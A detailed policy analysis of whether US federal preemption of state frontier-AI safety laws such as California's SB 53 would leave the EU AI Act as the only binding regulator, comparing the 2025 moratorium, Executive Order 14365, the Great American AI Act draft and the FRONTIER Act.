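# Would Preempting State AI Laws Leave the EU as the Only Binding Regulator of Frontier AI?

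## The argument and who makes it

Since the spring of 2025, Republicans in Congress and the Trump administration have tried several times to stop American states from regulating artificial intelligence (AI). The state laws at the centre of the dispute place safety duties on the few companies that build the most powerful AI models. The European Union's AI Act also places safety duties on these companies, because it covers any firm that offers such a model in Europe, wherever the firm is based. Some commentators conclude that if Congress blocks the state laws and enacts nothing in their place, only the EU will have enforceable safety rules for America's leading AI companies.

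Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. "Most capable" is hard to define in a statute, so legislators usually go by the computing power used in training, counted in arithmetic operations. METR (2026), a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists the thresholds in a guide to the relevant laws. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold at 10^26 operations and reserve most duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25.

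METR's guide covers California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the EU AI Act, but no federal statute. The three state laws closely resemble one another. Each requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, publish a report with each new model, and notify a state agency of serious safety incidents. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation in California and faces similar penalties in the other two states.

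### How Congress can displace a state law

Federal preemption means that federal law displaces state law under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which puts valid federal law above state law. People on all sides of the AI debate use "preemption" for measures that differ greatly in what, if anything, Congress puts in place of the state rules.

A moratorium temporarily bars states from enacting or enforcing laws on a subject, and it need not come with any federal rule. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, distinguishes it from preemption, which replaces state statutes with federal ones, whereas a moratorium only pauses the states' authority. Most writers nevertheless count a moratorium as a kind of preemption, since a state cannot enforce its law while the bar lasts. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in May 2025 as part of a budget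 bill. After weeks of bargaining had cut it to five years and tied it to broadband funding, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill (Bullock, *AI Federalism*, 2025).

If Congress writes its own rule, it has to decide what happens to stricter state rules. Floor preemption sets a federal minimum and lets more protective state laws stand, while ceiling preemption bars those laws too. For example, California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents, while New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours. If Congress set a seven-day deadline, a floor would displace California's slower deadline and leave the 72-hour rules in place. A ceiling would displace all three, giving developers in New York more time than the state intended.

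American law has many examples of both floors and ceilings. The Center for American Progress offers the Clean Air Act as a model floor, because states may adopt stronger protections than the federal baseline. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment, gives an example of a ceiling. Vermont required food companies to label genetically modified products. Less than a month after that law took effect, President Obama signed a federal act that barred all such state requirements and replaced them with a far weaker national standard.

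The last term is the savings clause, a provision listing the state laws that a preemption clause leaves in force. The 2025 moratorium exempted "generally applicable" laws, meaning those that treat AI like any other technology. It would have blocked a statute like SB 53, which singles out AI developers, but not an ordinary fraud statute.

### Why a European law reaches American companies

Under the AI Act, any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must follow the EU's rules for that model, even if the company is American. A general-purpose model is one that can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. American carmakers are in a similar position, since they must meet European crash standards for the cars they ship there. The Act does not apply to models that a company keeps out of Europe.

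The heaviest duties attach to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. According to METR, the safety and security requirements apply to every frontier company that has trained, or expects to train, a model above the EU threshold and that deploys it, or plans to deploy it, in the EU. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025. A year later the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained the power to enforce them. Developers can show compliance by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary EU document published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance by other means.

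### The five premises

Laid out step by step, the argument runs as follows.

1. States impose the only binding American rules written for frontier developers.
2. The preemption in question removes those rules and enacts no federal duties.
3. EU duties bind American developers and have real effect.
4. Those duties in practice govern American models, including the versions that Americans use at home.
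5. No other body binds these companies.

Conclusion: Brussels becomes the only binding regulator of frontier AI.

A rule is binding if a company risks a legal penalty by abandoning it. This definition excludes testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, because developers agree to that testing voluntarily.

Premise 1 also depends on the phrase "written for frontier developers". American AI companies are subject to fraud, consumer-protection and liability law like any other business, and Congress has passed a few narrow AI statutes. *EU's new AI code of practice could set regulatory standard* (Gross, 2025) cites the Take It Down Act, which deals with nonconsensual AI-generated intimate images. None of these laws requires a developer to assess whether its next model could help someone make a biological weapon. The premise is true as worded, but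 in December 2026 only one such statute is in effect, SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026. RAISE and SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will not require a safety framework or an independent audit until 2028.

The argument works only against proposals that fit premise 2. The 2025 moratorium fits, since Bullock says it would have virtually eliminated targeted state AI regulation and "replaced it with nothing". The Great American AI Act, a 2026 House discussion draft, does not fit, because it would freeze state AI laws for three years but also create federal duties. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls that draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but still judges it harmful on balance because it would preempt so many state laws. The FRONTIER Act, another House bill, also creates federal duties and so does not fit. Lau,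 Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is reworking it to preempt only less stringent state laws. They also report that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, so a bare moratorium now has little chance of becoming law soon.

Fu and Phillips-Robins reviewed a century of federal decisions on new technologies, from nuclear power to genetically modified food, and concluded that Congress typically displaces state law only when it supplies a rule of its own. They add that the Supreme Court has held that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also regulates the private companies in that field. On that reading, a moratorium without federal rules faces a constitutional difficulty as well as a political one. Bullock qualifies the historical point by citing the Airline Deregulation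 Act of 1978, in which Congress stopped states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services while it cut back federal control of the same things. But that law covered a narrow subject that regulators had known for decades, while the moratorium would have covered nearly every law aimed at AI.

Premise 2 could also come true without an act of Congress. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, directed the attorney general to form a task force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) counts that order, a White House legislative framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement as the main federal attempts of the past year to override state AI laws. None of them is a statute. If the task force persuaded a court to strike down SB 53,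 the state duties would end without federal duties to replace them. This route suits the argument better than the leading bills do, but it depends on courts accepting that the executive branch has a case. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, disputes that it does.

Premise 3 is about whether an American developer that ignored the AI Office would face legal consequences. Premise 4 depends on business choices, because the AI Act does not require a company to treat customers in Ohio as it treats customers in Lyon. The premise holds only if companies find one global process cheaper or safer than two. A company might comply fully in Europe and change nothing at home, in which case premise 3 would be true and premise 4 false.

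Without premise 4, a weaker form of the conclusion still holds. If the states cannot regulate these companies and neither Washington nor any other government does, the EU would be their only binding regulator, even if its rules had no effect outside Europe. But Americans would have little reason to mind that. People are alarmed by the idea that EU officials would set the terms for models Americans use every day, and that idea depends on premise 4.

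### Kendal's warning and Bradford's welcome

Two writers have come closest to stating the whole argument in public, and they want opposite things.

Donald Kendal directs the Emerging Issues Center at the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank. His Washington Times op-ed (2025) appeared on 17 December, six days after Trump signed the executive order. Kendal tells fellow conservatives that their distrust of regulation has misled them. He argues that the EU already regulates AI and does not answer to American voters. Because the AI Act reaches beyond Europe, he expects companies to follow its strictest European interpretation in every market, including the United States. In his view, a "hands off" policy therefore no longer limits government and amounts to surrender to EU policymakers. He wants Congress to enact its own narrow guardrails for free expression, privacy, due process and individual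 autonomy.

Kendal objects to federal inaction and does not defend the state laws. He lists California's bureaucracy among the things conservatives are right to fear. A statute that replaced every state AI law with a short list of federal duties would fully answer his complaint. His fears also differ from those behind the state frontier laws. He worries about political bias and the steering of opinion, and does not discuss weapons or loss of control.

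Kendal warns of fines of up to 7% of global revenue for content that European officials deem manipulative, exploitative or biased. But Article 99 of the AI Act reserves the 7% ceiling for prohibited practices, such as social scoring or manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, and biased output as such is not on that list. Fines on providers of general-purpose models fall under Article 101, which caps them at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million instead of €1.4 billion. When Kendal wrote, the AI Office could not yet impose even the smaller fine. This weakens his point but doesn't defeat it, since €600 million is still several hundred times the $1 million that California can seek for a single violation.

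Kendal also writes that the Act regulates whatever version of a model might reach a European user, even by accident. But the Act's duties for models apply when a developer decides to offer its model in the EU. The test based on where outputs end up is part of the Act's rules on AI systems, the finished products. He cites the EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive as a precedent, but it is weak evidence because no company had to comply with it yet when he wrote.

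Anu Bradford, a professor at Columbia Law School, gave a similar description four months earlier. She coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe, which happens because companies apply them everywhere or other governments copy them. Her August 2025 New York Times essay, which also ran in The Salt Lake Tribune as *Trump wants to let A.I. run wild. This might stop him*, followed the White House's AI Action Plan, a programme for cutting AI regulation. Bradford writes that Washington may be able to remove the rules at home but not in the rest of the world, and that companies must follow foreign rules if they want to sell abroad. She welcomes this and sees the American retreat as a chance for Europe to lead, provided it withstands tariff threats from Washington and pressure from its own industry to deregulate.

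Bradford's claim is more cautious than the five premises. She says that the effect "could at least partly hold" for AI, which falls well short of saying that EU duties govern American models in general. Most of her examples concern uses of AI, such as facial recognition in surveillance or automated decisions on hiring and credit, and only her remarks on the Code of Practice directly concern frontier developers. She doesn't discuss a ban on state laws either. In her essay, states could help spread European ideas, since a legislature could use EU rules as a template for an AI bill. A federal ban on state laws would prevent this and leave only the companies' own choices to bring EU rules to Americans.

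### Safety groups, legislators and industry

AI safety groups often make the first half of the argument, that preemption would leave a regulatory gap. In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (2025), a white paper on the 2025 moratorium, Iskandar Haykel of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warned of a "regulatory vacuum" with no federal alternative to the lost state rules, and named New York's RAISE bill among the measures at risk. He did not oppose preemption on principle and granted that a single national rule could spare small firms heavy compliance costs. His executive summary describes a danger to the public interest in the US and does not mention Brussels. Encode, another AI safety group, objected that Americans would lose protections they rely on "with no federal safeguards to take their place", and pointed to deepfake pornography and AI-driven fraud. No safety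 organisation appears to have publicly made the second half of the argument, that the EU would fill the gap, so the full argument should not be credited to the AI safety movement.

American legislators who oppose preemption have also mostly argued from domestic concerns. In a Washington speech covered by Route Fifty's *California senator dings ‘ham handed’ approach to AI preemption* (2026), Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53, attacked attempts to revive the moratorium and argued that states should be free to act while Congress does not. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said that a compromise version of the 2025 moratorium did nothing for children or consumers, according to the committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*. In June 2026, 203 state lawmakers from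 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze in the Great American AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) quotes their warning that technology companies would use the freeze in court to strike down state measures.

In Washington's most recent formal debate on federal preemption, on 1 December 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, faced the heads of a technology trade group and the Electronic Privacy Information Center. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports exchanges on state experiments, compliance costs and independent audits, but again none on European rule-making.

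The best evidence that some legislators are sympathetic to Kendal's point is second-hand. Jeff Le, who runs the consultancy 100 Mile Strategies, told States Newsroom that lawmakers in both parties tell him they do not want another country's laws to decide American rules. He named no lawmakers and was speaking about EU rules in general, so his remark does not show that any member of Congress would vote against preemption for this reason.

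Writers closer to industry also bring up Europe, usually to support preemption. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer (2025), a senior fellow at the free-market R Street Institute, told a House subcommittee that state governments were importing European-style regulation and that Congress had to stop "the Europeanization of American technology policy". He wants Congress to expressly preempt state rules on frontier models and to let CAISI oversee their safety. Thierer thinks European regulation is entering the US through state laws, whereas Kendal argues that EU rules already reach the US and that Congress has left regulation to Brussels. Thierer also doubts premise 4. According to States Newsroom, he testified that much of the world has not followed the EU, and that Britain, Japan, Singapore and several others have taken a less restrictive approach.

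Thierer and Kendal disagree less than they seem to. Both want Congress to set the national rule. They differ on whether that is urgent because the states are doing too much or because Washington isn't acting. A federal statute that imposed modest duties and barred states from going further would suit them both.

OpenAI makes a version of this argument in which American rules spread abroad. Its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* endorses state laws that mirror one another as a step towards a national standard, which would lay the foundation for a "US-led global AI framework". *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, says many frontier companies are likely to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, as many did with the EU's data protection law. The centre also suggests that a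 federal statute built on the states' template, and recognisable to Brussels, could extend American regulatory influence abroad. Both texts imply that Congress can affect whose rules become the common standard and that a moratorium on state laws without a federal standard would give up that chance, though neither claims that preemption would hand control to the EU.

### Two complaints that need separating

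The argument's conclusion describes who would hold binding power over frontier developers. A person can accept it and be pleased, as Bradford would be. Objections to it come from two different judgments that call for different remedies.

Kendal and the lawmakers Le describes argue on grounds of sovereignty that Americans should make the rules for American technology through people they elect. Any federal statute would largely meet this complaint, which is much more about who writes the rules than how strict they are. State laws do little to meet it, because EU duties applied to American developers five months before SB 53 took effect and would continue to apply if every state law stood. Preempting the state laws without replacing them would remove a domestic counterpart to the EU rules, but it would not cause the EU rules to apply.

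The protection complaint is that Americans would lose safeguards. Haykel and Encode make it without referring to Europe. Their objection depends on the content of the federal rule. A weak ceiling would leave the public worse off than the current state laws do, while a strong floor would satisfy them. The complaint also raises a question that Kendal can ignore, which is how much Americans are protected by duties that companies owe to a foreign regulator. Under SB 53, a developer reports a critical incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. Under the Code of Practice, it reports to the EU's AI Office, and California officials would learn of the incident only if someone passed the report on.

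The two complaints conflict at premises 3 and 4. If EU duties are strong and companies apply them worldwide, Americans lose their say over the rules but keep much of the protection. If the duties are weak, or companies apply them only in Europe, Americans lose the protection but very little self-government. Anyone who makes both complaints at full strength has to assume that the EU is both powerful and powerless.

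A narrower pair of claims is consistent. EU duties could be strong enough to shape how American companies test and document their models, and still follow a European list of dangers. METR's comparison shows how the risks listed in the EU's Code of Practice differ from those in SB 53. The Code requires developers to assess harmful manipulation, which SB 53 leaves out. SB 53 requires them to assess whether a model might commit murder, extortion or theft on its own, which has no separate heading in the Code.

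## What preemption would remove, and what each proposal puts in its place

Premise 1 is that, in the United States, only the states have binding rules written specifically for frontier developers. Premise 2 is that preemption would remove those rules without a federal replacement. Since the spring of 2025, seven federal measures have aimed to override state AI laws, and they differ greatly in the rules they would leave in place.

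### What the three state laws require

California's SB 53 is the template for the other two. It mainly requires a company to have a safety framework, in which the company sets its own safety thresholds and then has to keep to them. Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), approves of this light touch but considers it a weakness that a company can comply with a document that contains very little. He cites xAI, whose framework describes its risk practices briefly and in general terms, and California has no realistic way to demand more.

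SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. Section 4 bars frontier developers from punishing safety staff who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Ordinary whistleblower statutes mostly protect people who report violations, so they would do little for an engineer worried about a legal training run.

New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same transparency provisions and gives the state's Department of Financial Services some power to write detailed rules. The department could use that power to require fuller frameworks, but Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could supervise Californian software companies as rigorously as a federal department could.

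Illinois's SB 315 adds an independent audit requirement, starting in 2028. Auditors must show competence and follow generally accepted standards, but the statute gives no agency explicit power to define those terms. The company being audited also chooses and pays the auditor. Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble, with the threat of a later lawsuit as the only check.

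Two federal actions in mid-2026 came close to contradicting premise 1. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Then on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. The Commerce order was binding, but as Bullock notes, it rested on powers that Congress had not designed with frontier AI in mind, so premise 1 still holds as worded.

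### The 2025 moratorium

*Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) explains that the House's moratorium would have bound cities and counties as well as states. No state frontier law was in force at the time. If the president had signed the ten-year version in July 2025, it would have run until 2035, and SB 53, which California enacted that September, would have been unenforceable from the start.

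The House version fits premise 2 exactly, but the later Senate version fits it less well. The Senate's bar applied only to states that accepted new broadband money, so California could have refused the money and kept SB 53. The large developers would still have been bound by that law, and the EU would not have been the only binding regulator.

Republicans in Congress tried again in November 2025, this time through the annual defence bill. They had not published the text when Bullock wrote about the attempt, which also failed. He predicted that any future moratorium would have to come with substantive federal policy, because a bill outside the budget process needed the votes of seven Democratic senators to overcome a filibuster. The two House proposals of 2026 matched his prediction, as both had Democratic co-authors and included federal duties.

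### Why an executive order cannot displace a state law

Executive Order 14365 followed within weeks. Besides creating the task force to sue states, it directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and to deny certain federal broadband funds to states with laws on the list.

None of this cancels a state law. The Supremacy Clause gives precedence to the Constitution, federal laws made under it and treaties, but not to executive orders, which are instructions from the president to federal officials. An executive order can bind a state only if the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the president that power, and no act authorises a president to void state AI laws. A federal agency can sometimes displace state law by regulation, but only within the authority Congress has delegated to it. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made the same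 point four days after the signing, writing in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* that states cannot be blocked "through an executive order alone" (Butler, 2025).

The task force therefore has to persuade a judge. The order suggests two main arguments, that a state law conflicts with existing federal rules and that it unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce. Both look weak against SB 53. Conflict would be the government's most obvious claim, but it requires a federal rule for the state law to conflict with, and Congress has enacted none for frontier safety. The same lack of federal law makes the argument about Brussels attractive. The commerce argument is harder to make since the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on pork from closely confined pigs in 2023, although most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. SB 53 also doesn't favour Californian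 companies over outsiders, since several of the companies it regulates have their headquarters in California.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has proposed a theory that would help the task force. On 1 July 2026 it voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. According to Broadband Breakfast, EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement explains how an agency reads the statutes it enforces, and courts can disagree. Even if courts accepted the theory for Colorado's law, which concerned automated decisions about people, it would be hard to extend to the frontier laws, because the FTC's main statute forbids unfair and deceptive practices and a company that truthfully publishes its safety framework is not deceiving anyone.

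Federal pressure has nonetheless worked without a court ruling. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, and the state rewrote it before a judge had decided either case. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, and EPIC complained that it removed many of the safety and testing requirements. In Utah, Doug Fiefia's HB 286 would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, much as SB 53 does. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent, but in February the White House wrote to the leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to it. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill then died in the Senate.

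These episodes show how state duties could shrink without a federal statute replacing them, a possibility that premise 2 leaves out because it covers only preemption. They don't prove that a state would give up a frontier law already in force, since Colorado's law was of a different kind and Utah's bill never passed.

### The White House framework of March 2026

On 20 March 2026 the administration published a legislative framework setting out what it wants Congress to include in a national AI law. According to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026), its main provisions would protect children, shield consumers from scams and higher energy costs, let people block unauthorised digital copies of their voice or likeness, and forbid the government to coerce technology companies into altering AI content. The administration also asks Congress to preempt state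 AI laws that "impose undue burdens", but to spare general laws, zoning and the states' own use of AI.

The list contains no duty to assess or report catastrophic risk. The framework also opposes creating a new federal rulemaking body for AI and prefers existing regulators and industry-led standards. A statute that followed it closely would contain many federal rules, such as one on digital likenesses, and still satisfy premise 2, because none of them would replace what SB 53 requires on dangers such as weapons risk. People who ask only whether a preemption bill "includes a federal standard" can miss this.

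Whether SB 53 counts as an "undue burden" would depend on the statute's wording. The letter to Utah suggests that the White House would think so, since HB 286 followed the same pattern as SB 53. But the framework is not binding, and it leaves the statutory language to Congress.

### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released their discussion draft on 4 June 2026. Its three-year freeze would cover state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The law firm DLA Piper concluded in *US Federal* that this language could preempt all three state frontier laws, and Trahan's office agreed that the bill would federalise them.

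In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would owe the federal government much the same duties as they owe under the state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes safety frameworks, risk disclosures before each release, and checks by licensed independent auditors every six months. Penalties would run up to $1 million per violation per day. CAISI would become the regulator, with $300 million in funding over three years. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the provisions closely follow the state laws, though the federal definition of a critical safety incident is broader in some respects and narrower in others.

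Bullock thinks these duties would be stronger than the state ones. Commerce could set minimum standards for frameworks, which would address ones as thin as xAI's. It could also license auditors, keep them independent of the industry and withdraw licences from bad ones. He values the experience that federal officials would gain, because he expects that serious AI regulation, if it ever becomes necessary, will have to come from Washington. But he notes that it is unclear whether a company would have to act if an auditor found its precautions inadequate, and that the whistleblower section would protect only people who report violations of federal law.

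The transparency and audit duties and the bar on state laws would all expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Letting the Act lapse would not leave a permanent gap, because preemption does not repeal state statutes and California could enforce SB 53 again.

#### The dispute over its scope

Bullock calls the draft "net-negative as written" because of how much it would preempt. Its key phrase, "specifically regulating", appears in no existing preemption statute. He reads it as narrower than "relating to", which would cover any law connected to AI, and broader than "expressly regulates", which would cover only laws that name the forbidden subject. He expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice. In National Meat Association v. Harris, the Supreme Court struck down a Californian ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which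 federal law barred states from doing. By the same reasoning, a rule for chatbots that a company could satisfy only by retraining its model might count as regulating development.

On this reading, the draft would almost certainly preempt parts of Texas's AI statute, California's law on disclosing training data and Colorado's new law on automated decisions. It might also preempt child-safety rules for chatbots. Bullock worries more about what the draft would stop states from doing in 2027, 2028 and 2029. He sees SB 53 and its successors as a foundation, and expects stronger laws as the risks grow and become harder to deny.

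*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply in the newsletter Out of Control, argues that Bullock leaves out the word "model". The draft defines a model as a set of learned numerical weights, and its definition of development covers only work on those weights before release. Few companies do that work, but many build products on existing models. A savings clause expressly protects state laws on the deployment and use of such products. The reply also argues that chatbot rules don't force anyone to retrain a model, since an operator can comply by using filters, age checks, system prompts and human review. Idaho's child-safety law, one of Bullock's examples, expressly creates no liability for the model's developer when another company's chatbot violates it.

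The reply is more convincing about most existing laws. A company that has never trained a model can obey Idaho's statute, so it would be odd to call that statute a regulation of model development. But the bill's sponsors think the clause covers more than a handful of frontier laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office named California's training-data law and parts of its law on watermarking AI content as targets. The reply concedes that parts of the training-data law would fall. It also doesn't address Bullock's main worry, that preemption would block stronger frontier laws that states might pass during the three years. Those laws would regulate model development under any reading of the clause.

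The disagreement matters less for premise 2 than its length suggests. Neither writer doubts that the three frontier laws would be preempted or that federal duties would replace them. They disagree about laws on other subjects and about future state laws. If a state wanted in 2028 to require something of frontier developers that the federal Act did not, the Act would block it, and that could leave a real gap.

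### The FRONTIER Act

*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO among the draft's critics and two technology trade groups among its supporters. Obernolte and Trahan then split up the draft. Eleven bills on subjects such as research and the workforce cleared the House Science Committee in July, and the two put the frontier safety rules in the separate FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced on 23 July.

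The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Any company that trains a model above 10^26 operations must publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A large developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an independent auditor every year and send the government regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. A very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, must also retain a licensed assessor that reports at least every six months. The federal test would cover a laboratory that spends billions on AI but has little revenue, which the states' $500 million revenue threshold exempts from most duties.

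The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls unique. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. Most other violations, such as a company ignoring its own framework, would cost up to $1 million a day.

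An assessor would judge whether a company's precautions make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If the assessor recommended changes, the company would have to describe its response within 14 days, and the assessor would then have to say whether that response was adequate. No clause fines a company simply because the assessor finds its response inadequate. The bill relies on publicity and, in an emergency, on the Secretary. This partly addresses Bullock's complaint about the June draft.

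#### Preemption by subject

Section 9 replaces the disputed words of the June draft with a list of three areas in which states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers: transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause targets statutes such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. If a state argued that a duty already in force is not "new", a court would probably reject the argument, because the clause forbids enforcing such laws as well as adopting them and the sponsors named these statutes as targets.

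The bill leaves whistleblower rules off the list and has no whistleblower section of its own, so section 4 of SB 53 would survive. This is close to Bullock's recommendation that federal law displace state law only on subjects where it supplies a rule. Fu and Phillips-Robins found in their history for the Carnegie Endowment that Congress usually preempts state laws to stop conflicting rules from splitting up a national industry, to restrain outlier states or to draw on federal expertise. The bill's sponsors mostly give the first reason. The July announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), promises a single national standard in place of a patchwork of state laws.

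The FRONTIER Act would still create a gap, because Section 9's preemption takes effect on enactment and the framework and audit duties fall due a year later. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, California, New York and Illinois would lose their power to enforce framework rules that day. The federal system for receiving incident reports would be due by 28 August 2027, and the first federal frameworks and audits by 1 March 2028. Licensed assessments would start later still, because Commerce must first write the licensing rules and the duty begins a year after the first suitable licence.

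From the first day, companies would still have to publish a report with each new model. But for up to a year no American law would require them to maintain a safety framework, and for up to six months there might be nowhere to send an incident report. During that time EU law would be the only binding source of those duties. Congress could prevent this with one sentence postponing Section 9 until the federal duties begin.

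Section 9 would also leave a smaller but permanent gap in incident reporting. It would preempt state requirements to report any "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", including a material failure of a safety measure. The federal duty covers a shorter list of critical incidents, such as stolen model weights, loss of control and a model deceiving its developer in ways that raise catastrophic risk. States could not require frontier developers to report less serious failures, and no federal rule would require those reports.

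#### Who would enforce it

The Act's value as a replacement also depends on the Commerce Department's willingness to use it. Bullock, writing about the June draft, noted that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety. The FRONTIER Act would put Lutnick's department in charge of frameworks and licences, and only he could issue an emergency order. The bill also includes little detail on administration, a gap criticised in a LessWrong post titled *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The new Under Secretary for AI Security appears in the list of definitions, but none of the nine sections authorises money for the office, apart from fees to cover the cost of registering developers. The June draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year.

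As a safeguard, the sponsors would let state attorneys general opt in to receive the federal reports and sue developers for federal penalties. California could therefore still take a company to court over a missing framework if the federal government did not act. The U.S. attorney general could take over such a case, but if a court dismissed the federal suit without deciding the merits, the state could resume its own. If only an unwilling federal department could enforce the standard, premise 2 would nearly hold in practice, and this provision makes that outcome less likely.

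### From ceiling to floor

On 19 November 2026, after the elections, Trahan published a new summary that changes Section 9 to floor preemption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that she had not released the full text. According to Politico, as cited by Lau and colleagues, the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their own successors. Obernolte has not endorsed the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

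A floor, unlike a ceiling, requires a way to decide whether one law is more protective than another. Reporting deadlines are easy to compare, but whole statutes are not. SB 53 covers fewer developers than the FRONTIER Act but offers whistleblower protection that the Act lacks. The statutory text would have to settle whether courts compare the laws provision by provision, in which case much of SB 53 would survive, or as a whole, in which case it might not.

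Industry has reason to resist a federal floor. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through higher tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws of every kind, of which CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025 alone, so it is a poor guide to the cost of three similar frontier laws. Under a floor, the variation that CCIA objects to would remain only where states chose to go beyond the federal rule.

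### Which proposals fit premise 2

| Proposal | Position in December 2026 | State frontier duties removed | Federal frontier duties in their place | Fits premise 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium of 2025 | Defeated 99 to 1 in the Senate | All, for ten years in the House version | None | Yes |
| Executive Order 14365 | In effect | None unless a court strikes them down | None | Only through a successful lawsuit |
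| White House framework, March 2026 | A request to Congress | Probably all | None on catastrophic risk | Yes, if enacted as outlined |
| FTC policy statement | Proposed | None unless courts accept the theory | None | Only through a successful lawsuit |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Split into separate bills | Frameworks, incident reports and audits, for three years | The same duties, with licensed auditors, for three years | No |
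| FRONTIER Act as introduced | In committee | Frameworks, incident reports and audits, with no end date | The same duties, plus licensed assessors and emergency orders | No, apart from a gap of up to a year |
| Trahan's floor version | Summary published, text unreleased | Only those weaker than the federal rule | As above, with wider incident reporting | No |

The proposals that fit premise 2 have the least chance of passing. When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Republicans used a budget bill in 2025 because such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, but they will control neither chamber for the next two years, so they can't pass one alone. A moratorium in any other kind of bill would need the votes of at least 16 Democratic senators, even with every Republican in favor,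 to reach the 60 that end a filibuster. The co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission said that even the June draft, with all its federal duties, "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

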